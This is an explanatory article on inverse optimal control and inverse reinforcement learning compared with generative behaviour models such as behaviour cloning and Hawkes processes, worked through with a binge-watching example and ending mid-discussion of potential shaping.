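# Inferring what people optimise from their behaviour over time: inverse optimal control compared with generative models

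## Two ways to model what a person does over time

Inverse optimal control (IOC) is the problem of working out, from a record of what someone did, which costs that person was trying to keep low. The analyst assumes that the person chose well, or nearly well, by some standard, and then looks for that standard. Machine-learning researchers usually call the problem inverse reinforcement learning, and economists address a version of it when they estimate "dynamic discrete choice" models. A generative model of behaviour is a probability model fitted to produce records like the real one, with no claim about what the person aims at. Both kinds of model can start from the same data and predict it well, so a difficulty throughout the subject is how to tell whether a recovered cost function is the person's own or merely one that fits.

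### A viewer and another episode

Suppose a viewer decides each evening whether to watch another episode of a series. The *state* is the viewer's situation when they decide, such as how tired they are and whether the last episode ended on a cliffhanger. The *action* is to watch or to stop. The *dynamics* are the rule, possibly random, by which a state and an action lead to the next state. Watching late, for example, makes the viewer likely, but not certain, to be tired the next evening. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions over many evenings. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a 70% chance of watching when the viewer is rested and the last episode ended on a cliffhanger.

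The *cost function* c(s, a) attaches a number to each state s and action a, and the viewer supposedly keeps the total low. (Much of the literature writes rewards or utilities, which are the same thing with the sign reversed.) Tomorrow's costs may weigh less than tonight's, so the total includes a *discount factor* β between 0 and 1. A cost one step later counts β times as much as the same cost now, a cost two steps later β² times, and so on:

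total cost = c(s₀, a₀) + β c(s₁, a₁) + β² c(s₂, a₂) + …

The forward problem runs from cost to behaviour. Given the cost function, the dynamics and β, find the policy with the lowest expected total. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that covers both economics and machine learning, set out the standard tool for this, the Bellman equation. In terms of costs it reads

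V(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the lowest total cost the viewer can expect from state s onwards, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. So the best action minimises the sum of tonight's cost and the discounted cost of everything that follows.

Suppose that stopping gives the viewer 2 units of discomfort tonight, because the story stays unresolved, while watching gives none tonight but 3 tomorrow, from tiredness. Suppose also that later evenings don't matter. Tomorrow's tiredness counts as 2.7 if β = 0.9, so the viewer should stop, but only 1.5 if β = 0.5, in which case the viewer should watch.

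The inverse problem is to infer rewards from behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) points out that the problem is inverse because the data contain states, actions and next states, but no rewards. In the example, an analyst who knows that the penalty for stopping is 2 and sees the viewer watch every night learns only that the discounted penalty for tiredness is at most 2. An impatient viewer and one who hardly minds being tired would produce the same data. This is a small example of non-uniqueness, which has its own mathematical literature.

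Real people also do different things in what looks like the same state. Unless two actions tie, the Bellman equation picks out a single best action, so a strictly optimal viewer would never watch one evening and stop the next in the same state. Analysts therefore add a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how costs turn into choices. Economists commonly assume that the viewer responds to something the analyst cannot see, such as a phone call from a friend, so a deliberate choice looks random. The recovered cost function depends on which behavioural model the analyst uses.

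*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) gives a general description that makes this dependence clear. It calls the forward step a planner, which maps parameters, such as a utility function, a discount factor or a mistaken belief about the dynamics, to a distribution over trajectories. The inverse step goes from observed behaviour back to parameters. Together, the two steps project the observed behaviour onto the set of behaviours that the chosen parameters can generate. Some member of this set will usually be closest to the observed behaviour, so an analyst can obtain a cost function even for a viewer who has no stable aims. Obtaining a cost function is therefore not in itself evidence that the viewer had one.

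### Fitting the record without aims

The simplest generative alternative is *behaviour cloning*, which fits a policy directly to recorded states and actions by supervised learning, with the state as input and the action as output. If the viewer was rested and the story was on a cliffhanger on 200 recorded evenings, and the viewer watched on 140 of them, the cloned policy gives watching a probability of 0.7 in that state. When there are many states, a regression or a neural network replaces the counting. Rawat and Rust stress that behaviour cloning does not assume the actions were optimal.

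Errors in cloning can compound over time. A small error in the policy can lead a simulated viewer into a state that the real viewer rarely visited, where the model has few examples to learn from and so makes larger errors. Cloning works best with a lot of data.

The *Hawkes process*, a model that Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, describes the timing of events in continuous time. Each event raises the rate of further events for a while. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, review its uses for earthquakes and their aftershocks, for stock-market transactions, and for posts that provoke other posts. Write ρ(t) for the rate at time t, given everything that happened before. Then

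ρ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − Tᵢ)

where the sum runs over the times Tᵢ of all earlier events. In words: the current rate is a constant background rate μ plus a contribution from every past event, and the size of the contribution depends on how long ago the event was. The usual choice is φ(u) = α e^(−δu), a jump of size α that fades at speed δ.

For the viewer, let an event be the start of an episode, and suppose that μ is 0.02 per hour, α is 0.6 per hour and δ is 1 per hour. After a long break, the rate is 0.02 per hour, or about one episode every two days. It jumps to 0.62 just after an episode begins, then falls to about 0.24 after one hour and 0.05 after three hours if the viewer doesn't start another. Each new episode adds another 0.6 to the current rate, so episodes cluster into binges.

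The ratio α/δ, here 0.6, is the average number of further episodes that one episode sets off directly. Including the episodes those set off, the expected total is 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5. The ratio has to stay below 1, or the process has no stable long-run rate. To fit the model, an analyst typically chooses the parameters that make the observed times most probable. This means maximising the sum of log ρ at the times episodes began, minus the integral of ρ over the whole period, so that the fitted rate is high when the viewer watched and low when they did not.

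*A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to tweets and retweets about a YouTube video. It separates events that come from external sources, which the background rate represents, from events that earlier events trigger. This is a substantive description of how attention spreads, but no term in the equation represents a goal. The formula is the same whether one episode raises the rate of the next because the viewer loves the series or because the next one starts automatically.

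### The contrast in social science

In *Learning to Optimize via Wasserstein Deep Inverse Optimal Control*, Wang, Song and Zha (2018) argued for inverse optimal control over generative models in studying people online. They described the usual practice of developing a generative model and fitting it to behavioural data as "phenomenological". They proposed instead to treat the user as a reinforcement learning algorithm that acts to lower its own cost function, and to infer that function.

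Their reason was that users typically optimise something, so a model that leaves this out might not be expressive enough. They contrast two people on a social network, one who is easily influenced and mostly retweets friends, and one who posts about their own life whatever their friends are doing. In their view, these two people have different cost functions, and a platform that knew users' cost functions could understand the causes of their behaviour and tailor its services.

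The example is weaker than it looks because a Hawkes model can cover several users at once and let one person's message raise the rate of another's. Laub and colleagues illustrate this extension with a social network. When fitted, such a model gives the easily influenced user a large response to friends' posts and the self-centred user a small one, but it doesn't explain why they respond that way. The first user may want the friends' approval, or the friends' posts may fill the screen. The right cost function would distinguish these possibilities, but using one relies on the assumption that users optimise, which the argument doesn't establish.

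The two approaches partly overlap. The 2018 method starts from *baseline behaviour*, meaning what a user would do without trying to lower the cost, and Wang and colleagues expect a Hawkes-type process to model this baseline for online activity.

### Where the question came from

The economist Paul Samuelson took up an early form of the question in 1938, when he began the work now known as revealed preference theory. The theory infers what consumers prefer from what they buy, which ties utility to observable choices. Samuelson's consumers chose between bundles of goods. The viewer's problem also involves time, because tonight's choice changes tomorrow's situation.

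Control engineers came to the dynamic version by a different route. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) took a control law as given and tried to find every cost function for which it is optimal. He solved the problem for a narrow class of systems, those that are linear with a single control variable and quadratic costs. A stable control law in this class is optimal if and only if its "return difference", which is one plus the gain around the feedback loop, has an absolute value of at least one at all frequencies. Roughly, this means that the feedback never amplifies a disturbance, whether slow or fast.

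Some stable control laws fail the condition, and no cost function of the permitted kind exists for them. The claim that a behaviour is optimal for something could therefore turn out false, a feature that later work often lost. In the same decade, research for NASA applied the inverse problem to human operators at manual controls, assuming that the operator tries to optimise.

In economics, the dynamic problem became part of *structural* econometrics, which tries to infer the preferences and beliefs behind choices, whereas *reduced-form* econometrics summarises the choices themselves. John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines is the standard early example. A worn engine costs more to run, but a new one has a large upfront cost, so the timing of replacements is evidence of how the decision-maker weighs the two. Rawat and Rust recount that the study extended an existing statistical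 model of one-off choices to choices with future consequences. They also argue that structural models relate to reduced-form models as inverse reinforcement learning relates to imitation.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They named two uses: acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert, and finding out what reward function a natural system is optimising. They thought a reward function would carry over to new settings better than a policy, and called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018). They also saw that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which any policy is optimal.

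Imitating a person and learning what they optimise require different things of a reward function. Someone who wants a helicopter to fly like an expert's can use any reward function that produces good flying. Jarrett and colleagues observe that most work in this literature treats the inferred utility function mainly as a mathematical intermediary for mimicking the demonstrator. A psychologist or an economist who wants to learn what a person optimises is therefore using a method that its developers tested mostly on imitation.

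Economists and machine-learning researchers worked for decades on models that Kang proves are the same probabilistic model, given matching assumptions about scale. Economists attribute the randomness in choices to influences the analyst cannot see, while machine-learning researchers attribute it to a bonus for varied behaviour. No one can tell from a record of states and actions which explanation is right.

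### What a model may be for

An analyst may want any of three things from a model of the viewer, and evidence that the model provides one of them isn't necessarily evidence that it provides the others.

We can test how well a model predicts behaviour under the same conditions by hiding some of the evenings, fitting the model to the rest, and checking its predictions against the hidden ones. Generative models are designed for this task, and a cost function has no built-in advantage. If inverse optimal control predicts better, the cost function may have helped, or the method may just have had a more flexible form or a better description of the state.

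**Prediction under new conditions.** Suppose the streaming service puts a two-minute advertisement before each episode. A cloned policy was learned from data that include no such evenings. An analyst with a cost function can add a term for the wait and solve the forward problem again to get a new policy. The econirl documentation page *Bus engine replacement* describes this difference for Rust's problem. After a change in payoffs or dynamics, methods that recover a reward compute a new policy, while methods that learned only a policy keep the old one. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that, for this reason, structural models are the better guide to the effects of a change in government policy.

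Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the highest tax rates on new cars in the world. The rate had varied too little for anyone to estimate the effect of a cut from past data, so Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated consumers' preferences under the high tax and computed what would happen under other taxes. In their model, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol leaves most citizens better off, raises total revenue from cars and cuts carbon dioxide emissions. Denmark would have to change the taxes to test these predictions. Reduced-form models can also make some predictions of this kind where a policy has varied enough in the past.

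Such a prediction also requires the cost function to stay the same when conditions change. If the recovered "cost of watching" includes the small effort of pressing a button, it will be wrong once the service introduces autoplay.

Suppose a viewer stays up watching until one every night and regrets it every morning. An analyst who assumes near-optimal choice will infer that stopping is very costly to this person, and may predict quite accurately how autoplay would change the hours watched. But the analyst can use the inferred cost function to judge whether autoplay makes the viewer better off only if that function is the viewer's own. Rawat and Rust count such welfare judgements among the main advantages of structural models over reduced-form ones. Recording more evenings would not show whether the cost function is the viewer's own. That requires other evidence, such as the viewer's considered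 judgement, or an experiment in which the researcher set the costs and knows what the method should find.

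## How a cost function is computed from recorded behaviour

Most methods of inverse optimal control use a formula that predicts behaviour from a candidate cost function, then search for the candidate whose predictions best match the recorded behaviour. The formula includes assumptions about what the person would have done without those costs and how strongly costs influence them. Wang and colleagues start from a version that makes both assumptions explicit, and many of the other methods are closely related to it.

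### Cost against effort

A viewer's streaming service starts the next episode automatically. After the first episode, the viewer may watch two more, one more or none, so there are three possible trajectories. Under the baseline behaviour, P, the viewer makes no effort to control how many episodes they watch, and the trajectories have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each further episode adds 1 to the viewer's cost through tiredness, so the trajectories have costs of 2, 1 and 0.

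The viewer chooses a new distribution Q over the trajectories τ to make this total as small as possible:

Σ Q(τ) c(τ) + λ Σ Q(τ) log [ Q(τ) / P(τ) ]

The first sum is the expected cost. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P, written KL(Q‖P), which is zero when Q and P are the same and grows as Q moves away from P. Wang and colleagues interpret this divergence as the money or time it takes to change one's usual behaviour. The temperature λ sets its weight.

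The best distribution is

Q*(τ) = P(τ) exp(−c(τ)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ P(τ) exp(−c(τ)/λ)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives c(τ) = −λ log[Q*(τ)/P(τ)] − λ log Z. Substituting this for the cost turns the viewer's total into λ KL(Q‖Q*) − λ log Z. The last term doesn't depend on Q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if Q equals Q*, so Q* alone minimises the total.

With λ = 1, the products P·exp(−c) are about 0.068, 0.110 and 0.200. Dividing them by their sum, 0.378, gives probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The viewer now stops after the first episode on about 53% of evenings, up from 20%. The total is 0.97, of which 0.65 is tiredness and 0.32 is effort. Following the baseline would have given a total of 1.3, all of it tiredness, and never watching another episode would have given 1.61, all of it effort.

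### Fitting the cost to the record

The analyst sees the evenings but not the costs. Write c_θ for a cost function with adjustable parameters θ. Maximum likelihood chooses the θ that makes the recorded trajectories most probable, which means minimising

(average of c_θ over the recorded trajectories) / λ + log Z_θ

The first term favours low costs for what the person did. The second keeps the analyst from assigning low costs to everything, because Z rises when costs fall across the board.

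Let the cost be θ times the number of further episodes. The slope of the expression above is the average number of further episodes in the record minus the average that the model predicts, all divided by λ. At θ = 0 the model predicts the baseline, 1.3 further episodes an evening. The recorded average is 0.65, so the analyst raises θ. At θ = 1 the two averages are equal, so the search stops.

Maximum-entropy IOC starts from this matching of averages. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a later refinement of it, which allows for chance events, the most popular formulation of the problem. The analyst lists features of behaviour, such as episodes watched or hours slept, and assumes that the cost is a weighted sum of them. Any model that reproduces the person's average features must then have the same expected cost as the person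 under the true weights, whatever those are. Many models reproduce these averages, and many sets of weights lead to such models. The maximum-entropy rule selects the model with the highest entropy, −Σ Q log Q, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond the matched averages. The cost weights are the Lagrange multipliers of the matching constraints, meaning the values that make the constraints hold.

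The two derivations agree if the baseline is uniform. If each of N possible trajectories has probability P(τ) = 1/N, then KL(Q‖P) equals log N minus the entropy of Q, so staying close to the baseline means keeping entropy high. Wang and colleagues conclude that maximum-entropy IOC is the special case of their formula in which a person who made no effort would be equally likely to follow any trajectory. They doubt that this assumption suits people online, whose activity comes in bursts even without effort.

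Computing Z takes the most computation because it sums over every possible trajectory, and a hundred yes-or-no decisions produce about 10³⁰ of them. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, estimates Z from a sample of trajectories drawn from a second distribution. It weights each trajectory to correct for how likely that distribution was to produce it, and repeatedly moves the distribution closer to the current Q*.

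### What the baseline and the temperature do to the answer

With three trajectories the analyst can skip the search and solve for the costs directly:

c(τ) = −λ log [ Q(τ) / P(τ) ] + a constant

The constant has no effect on behaviour, so the table sets the lowest cost to zero.

| Further episodes | Baseline | Behaviour | Cost with the right assumptions | Cost with a uniform baseline | Cost with λ = 2 |
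|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5 | 0.179 | 2 | 1.08 | 4 |
| One | 0.3 | 0.292 | 1 | 0.59 | 2 |
| None | 0.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three cost functions reproduces the behaviour exactly when combined with the assumptions that produced it. The analyst who assumes a uniform baseline doesn't account for autoplay, so they attribute its effect to the viewer's tastes and infer a cost for two more episodes that is only about half the true one. The analyst who assumes λ = 2 doubles the cost of effort, so they infer that tiredness must also be twice as bad to have changed the viewer's behaviour this much.

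Analysts usually fix the temperature by convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets it to 1 and interprets the results in those units, because behaviour alone doesn't separate the temperature from the scale of the rewards. This is harmless when studying one person but can mislead when comparing people, because if two people have the same costs, the one who chooses more noisily will look as if they care less.

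There is no similar convention for choosing the baseline. Even a uniform baseline depends on how the analyst divides up behaviour. If "two more episodes" is split into two trajectories, one for the same series and one for a different series, a uniform baseline gives two-episode evenings a probability of a half instead of a third. A generative model fitted to the viewer's record is a worse baseline, because the record shows what the viewer did while trying to keep costs down. If the model fits the record perfectly, P equals Q and the recovered cost is the same for every trajectory. The baseline has to come from somewhere else, such as a period or a group in which people had no reason to make that effort.

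### Moving trajectories instead of reweighting them

The Kullback-Leibler formula can only make baseline trajectories more or less common, so it gives no probability to anything the baseline rules out. It also ignores how similar two trajectories are. If the model predicts exactly 60 minutes of viewing and the viewer watched for 61, the model is penalised as heavily as if the viewer had watched all night. Wang and colleagues were particularly worried about this second problem because they expected the record and the model's predictions to overlap poorly in human data, which makes training with this divergence unreliable.

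They replaced it with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability, and how much of it, to turn one distribution into the other. The person now minimises expected cost plus λ times the Wasserstein distance from the baseline. If the baseline is a sample of trajectories, the problem splits into one small problem per trajectory. Each baseline trajectory τ⁰ moves to

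τ*(θ) = the τ that minimises c_θ(τ) + λ d(τ⁰, τ)

where d is the ordinary distance between two trajectories. The analyst needs only examples of baseline behaviour, and no formula for its probabilities.

In a small example, x is the number of hours watched in an evening, the cost is θx²/2 with θ = 1, λ is 2, and the distance is the difference in hours. A baseline evening of three hours moves to two, because cutting the third hour lowers the cost by 2.5 and adds only 2 in effort. Any cut below two hours would save less than the effort it adds, so a baseline evening of one hour stays the same.

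To fit θ, Wang and colleagues minimise the Wasserstein distance between the recorded trajectories and the moved ones. They do this with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network looks for a smooth function whose average differs as much as possible between the real and the predicted trajectories, and the cost function adjusts to shrink the difference. The adjustment requires the rate at which τ* changes with θ, although τ* is itself the result of a minimisation. Implicit differentiation supplies it. Write g(θ, τ) for the quantity that τ* minimises. The slope of g in τ is zero at τ*, and it has to stay zero as θ changes, which gives

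dτ*/dθ = −[∂²g/∂τ²]⁻¹ ∂²g/∂θ∂τ

In the example this is −x/θ, or −2 for the evening when viewing moved to two hours. Raising θ from 1 to 1.01 therefore cuts viewing that evening by about 0.02 hours. (The general lemma in the paper's appendix leaves out the minus sign, which would imply that the viewer watches more as watching becomes costlier.) The formula doesn't apply to the one-hour evening, because g has a kink at the baseline. A small change in θ doesn't change the viewing time that evening, so that evening contributes nothing to the fit.

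### One decision at a time

Both versions so far let the person choose among whole trajectories, which is reasonable if the person controls everything in them, but often chance plays a part. For example, suppose stopping costs 1, while watching leads with equal probability to a cost of 0 (the viewer sleeps well) or 4 (the viewer sleeps badly). Watching costs 2 on average, so stopping is better. But with λ = 1 and a baseline in which watching and stopping are equally likely, the trajectory formula predicts that the viewer watches 58% of the time and sleeps badly on fewer than 2% of the evenings spent watching, because it treats sleep quality as something the viewer can choose.

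Gleave and Toyer describe the corresponding fault in maximum-entropy IOC. The entropy of a whole trajectory includes the randomness of the dynamics, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The refined version uses *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness of the person's actions given what they know when they act. If the dynamics are deterministic, the two methods are equivalent.

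With causal entropy the problem becomes a sequence of single decisions. Let C(s, a) be the total cost of taking action a in state s and then carrying on as usual:

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = −λ log Σₐ exp(−C(s, a)/λ)

π(a | s) = exp(−C(s, a)/λ) / Σₐ′ exp(−C(s, a′)/λ)

The first two lines form the *soft Bellman equation*. It replaces the minimum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smooth average of the costs, weighted heavily towards the lowest. The third line is the *softmax* rule, under which lower-cost actions are more likely but every action has some chance. (This version assumes a uniform baseline policy. With any other baseline, each exponential is multiplied by the action's probability under that policy.) Under this rule, the viewer in the sleep example watches 27% of the time. As λ falls towards zero, the probability of the lowest-cost action rises towards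 one and the soft Bellman equation approaches the ordinary one.

Modelling choices as random is more realistic, and it also lets an analyst calculate a penalty instead of only bounding it. In the earlier example, an analyst who knew that stopping carried a penalty of 2 and saw the viewer watch every night could conclude only that the discounted penalty for tiredness was at most 2. Suppose instead that the viewer watches on 70% of nights and follows the softmax rule with λ = 1. Watching must then carry a penalty log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 lower than stopping, so the discounted penalty for tiredness is 1.15. This result depends on the assumed form of the noise, and with λ = 2 the same 70% gives 0.31.

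### The same model in economics

The soft Bellman equation and the softmax rule are also the equations of the standard dynamic discrete choice model, but economists derive them from different assumptions. They assume that each evening the viewer receives a bonus for each action, which the analyst cannot see, and takes the action with the lowest C(s, a) minus its bonus. The bonuses are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right.

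Kang proves the equivalence from two properties of the Gumbel distribution. If an independent Gumbel draw is added to each number in a list, the probability that a given entry is the largest is exactly the softmax formula, and the expected value of the largest entry is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the summed exponentials. The same two formulas hold for someone who has no private bonuses but values entropy for its own sake. Since the formulas agree for a single decision, and each decision affects the one before it only through V, they agree for the whole sequence. The scale of the Gumbel draws corresponds to λ.

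Rawat and Rust see no clear reason, from an economist's standpoint, why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. They point to Matějka and McKay (2015), who derived the softmax formula from the cost of learning about one's options, though only for one-off choices. The economists' account also has a weakness, since it assumes that the bonuses are independent from one evening to the next, and a week-long cold would violate that assumption.

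Economists developed two main ways of estimating the model. Rust's *nested fixed-point* algorithm has an outer loop that tries values of θ and an inner loop that solves the soft Bellman equation for each one. The outer loop keeps the θ that makes the recorded choices most likely. The inner loop always converges, because each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most β, but it can be slow. With β = 0.99, it takes nearly 700 passes to guarantee a thousandfold reduction in error. Newton's method needs far fewer steps, but the work in each step grows with the cube of the number of states, and six state variables with ten levels each make a million states.

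In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a shortcut that avoids solving the problem again for each θ. Taking the logarithm of the softmax rule for two actions gives

C(s, a) − C(s, a′) = −λ [ log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s) ]

So the observed choice frequencies already reveal the differences in total cost between actions. If the analyst also knows the cost of one action in every state, call it a₀, then

V(s) = c(s, a₀) + λ log π(a₀ | s) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′)

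Everything here is known or can be estimated except V, which enters linearly. The analyst solves for V once and then gets all the other costs by subtraction. Kang's example is a version of Rust's bus-engine problem in which the analyst already knows the cost of a new engine, whereas Rust estimated it. Assuming that this cost is known is a normalisation, and the theory of which cost functions are consistent with the same behaviour covers what the assumption hides.

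The shortcut needs better data because it relies on reliable choice frequencies in every state. If the viewer never stopped in some state, the observed frequency of stopping there is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Noise in the frequencies also makes the estimates less precise than Rust's. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) recover the lost precision by using the estimated θ to update the choice probabilities and repeating the estimation. Both classical methods also need the dynamics, and Kang notes that when analysts use simulation for the Hotz-Miller step, errors in the estimated dynamics build up over roughly 1/(1 − β) steps.

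Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, avoid estimating the dynamics. They fit a neural network so that its choice probabilities match the recorded choices and its total costs satisfy the soft Bellman equation on the recorded transitions. Minimising the squared gap between the two sides of that equation isn't enough to impose the second requirement. Each recorded decision has only one next state, so squaring the gap adds the variance of V across the next states that might have occurred. More data doesn't remove this variance, so their method estimates it with a second network and subtracts it. Without the Bellman requirement, the method reduces to behaviour cloning, and Kang and colleagues conclude that imitation is strictly easier than inferring costs.

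### Making the optimality conditions hold

Researchers who study human movement often use *inverse KKT* methods, which don't require solving for the best movement at all. Solving for it repeatedly is slow, because even a reach of the arm is a long series of joint angles. The methods are named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which a solution to a constrained optimisation problem must normally satisfy.

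*Structured Jacobian Construction for Motion Optimization with High-Order Time Derivatives* (2026) sets out the usual form. The analyst lists candidate costs c₁, c₂ and so on, such as the jerkiness of the movement or the rate at which joint torques change, and assumes that the person minimises a weighted sum of them. At the minimum, no small change to the movement x can improve the sum. Without constraints, this means

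w₁ ∇c₁(x) + w₂ ∇c₂(x) + … = 0

where ∇ is the slope with respect to x. In the forward problem the weights are known and x is unknown. Here the analyst has recorded x, so the only unknowns are the weights, and the equation is linear in them. Constraints such as the laws of motion add further terms, each with its own unknown multiplier, and *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) solves for weights and multipliers together. A constraint that the movement doesn't reach, such as a joint limit, has a multiplier of zero in *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* (2023).

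If the viewer watches for x hours in an evening, one candidate cost is (x − 4)², for falling short of the four hours it would take to finish the story, and the other is x², for tiredness. On an evening of one hour, their slopes are −6 and 2. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 make these cancel, so one hour is the best choice under those weights. On an evening of two hours, the slopes are −4 and 4, which cancel only if the weights are equal. No pair of positive weights makes the slopes cancel on both evenings, so the analyst takes the pair with the smallest sum of squared errors, 0.375 and 0.625. The best choice under that pair is an hour and a half, which the viewer did not choose on either evening.

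*Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (2024) contrasts inverse KKT with the two-level method, which solves the forward problem for each candidate cost function and compares the predicted movement with the measured one. Inverse KKT skips the forward problem and measures fit by the error in the optimality conditions. This is much faster, but a small error in the conditions does not guarantee a small error in the movement. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a movement that maximises the cost can satisfy them too.

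Incomplete recordings also make the inferred weights less reliable. *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (2018) reports a simulation with three known weights in which the estimates from KKT-based methods depended heavily on where in the movement the recording began. What a person does now depends on what they intend to do after the recording stops, and the methods have to rely on a guess about that part.

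The leftover error can still be used to test whether someone minimises a cost of the listed kind. If no weights bring the error close to zero, that claim is false. Kalman's condition can likewise rule out such a claim for linear systems.

### Any behaviour has a cost function

That protection depends on the list of candidate costs being short. Return to the trajectory formula and let the cost be any function at all. Take whatever distribution Q describes the person's behaviour, provided the baseline gives some probability to everything the person does, and define

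c(τ) = −λ log [ Q(τ) / P(τ) ]

Then P·exp(−c/λ) equals Q. So every generative model describes behaviour that is optimal for some cost function, and the analyst can write that function down without learning anything about the person.

The Hawkes process is an example. Take as the baseline a viewer who starts episodes at a constant rate μ, and let ρ(t) be the rate in the fitted Hawkes model. The cost of a trajectory is then

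c = λ [ ∫ (ρ(t) − μ) dt − Σ log(ρ(Tᵢ)/μ) ]

With the numbers used earlier, an episode that starts just after another lowers the total by log(0.62/0.02), or 3.4 in units of λ, and each episode adds 0.6 through the integral. Describing this viewer as having a taste for episodes in quick succession adds no information to the Hawkes model.

The same holds for individual decisions, since Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the logarithm of the observed policy is a reward function that reproduces the policy. A cloned policy can therefore be converted into the cost function c(s, a) = −λ log π(a | s). This cost makes V zero in every state, so it describes a person who gives no thought to the future.

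A cost function based only on the logarithm of the policy can predict behaviour wrongly when the dynamics change. Suppose a viewer watches on 70% of nights because stopping has a penalty of 2 and tiredness has a discounted penalty of 1.15. On holiday the viewer can sleep in, so watching no longer leads to tiredness, and these penalties predict watching on 88% of nights. The logarithm of the policy still predicts 70%, because it includes no separate cost for tiredness.

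Van der Laan and colleagues show, however, that if the service removes an option but doesn't change the dynamics or the discount factor, an analyst can solve the forward problem with the logarithm of the old policy as the reward and get the same prediction as with the true reward. This narrows the usual case for inverse optimal control, because an analyst can predict behaviour under some new conditions from a good cloned policy, knowledge of the dynamics and the assumption of soft optimality, without finding the person's own cost function.

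Inverse optimal control therefore differs from a generative model in two commitments that the analyst adds to the formula. One is a restriction on the cost. "Each further episode costs the same" uses one number to account for two independent frequencies, so the record could contradict it, though the contradiction can be hard to detect. If the analyst wrongly assumes a uniform baseline and keeps this restriction, the best-fitting frequencies are 0.174, 0.302 and 0.524, while the actual ones are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. A standard test at the 5% level would need about 7,300 evenings, or twenty years, to have an even chance of detecting the difference.

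The other commitment is that the cost stays fixed when conditions change, and here the predictions of the analysts in the table diverge much sooner. Suppose the service switches off autoplay, so that the three trajectories would be equally likely if the viewer made no effort. The analyst with the right baseline expects the viewer to stop after the first episode on 67% of evenings, while the analyst who had assumed a uniform baseline expects no change from 53%. The analyst with the wrong temperature also predicts 67%, so this experiment wouldn't expose that mistake, but a fee for each further episode would. If the fee is worth 1 on the viewer's own scale of cost, the new probability of each trajectory is proportional to its old probability times exp(−charge/λ). This prediction doesn't depend on the baseline, so the analysts who assumed λ = 1 both predict 80%, while the one who assumed λ =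 2 predicts 69%.

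## Mathematical results on which cost functions the same behaviour allows

An analyst with the right behavioural model and an unlimited record still can't work out a person's whole cost function. Infinitely many cost functions fit the behaviour, even if the analyst knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each state, as well as the dynamics, the baseline, the temperature and the discount factor.

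The simplest ambiguities arise when the person is assumed to optimise exactly. If all costs are zero, every policy is optimal, as Ng and Russell noted. Multiplying every cost by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies. If the person always takes the same action in a given state, a cost function that assigns 0 to that action and 1 to every other fits perfectly.

Noisy choice removes these cases. Under the softmax rule, a person with zero costs would follow the baseline, so an analyst who sees any other behaviour can reject that explanation. Doubling every cost makes choices more decisive, so an analyst who knows λ can infer the scale of the costs. Adding the same constant to every cost still doesn't affect behaviour, because it changes the total by the same amount whatever the person does. This ambiguity is harmless, but a much more important one also remains.

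### Shifting cost from one evening to another

*Potential shaping* starts by choosing any number Φ(s), called the potential, for each state. The new cost function is

c′(s, a) = c(s, a) + Φ(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

The person now pays Φ(s) for being in state s, but gets a refund one step earlier, equal to the discounted charge they should expect. Over a whole trajectory the expected extra cost is the average of

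Φ(s₀) − β Φ(s₁) + β Φ(s₁) − β² Φ(s₂) + β² Φ(s₂) − …

Everything cancels except Φ(s₀). The person can't change their starting state, so the total cost of every policy changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

For noisy choice, suppose C(s, a) and V(s) solve the soft Bellman equation for c. Then C(s, a) + Φ(s) and V(s) + Φ(s) solve it for c′. The same Φ(s) is added to the cost of every action in state s, so it cancels in the softmax rule and the choice probabilities stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the result for exact optimisation in 1999, and Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to noisy choice with any baseline.

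Anna and Ben are two hypothetical viewers. Each is either rested or tired, and each evening they either watch another episode or stop. Watching makes them tired the next evening, and stopping makes them rested. Both have β = 0.9, λ = 1 and a uniform baseline.

| | Anna's cost | Ben's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rested, watches | 0 | 1.8 |
| Rested, stops | 1 | 1 |
| Tired, watches | 2 | 1.8 |
| Tired, stops | 3 | 1 |

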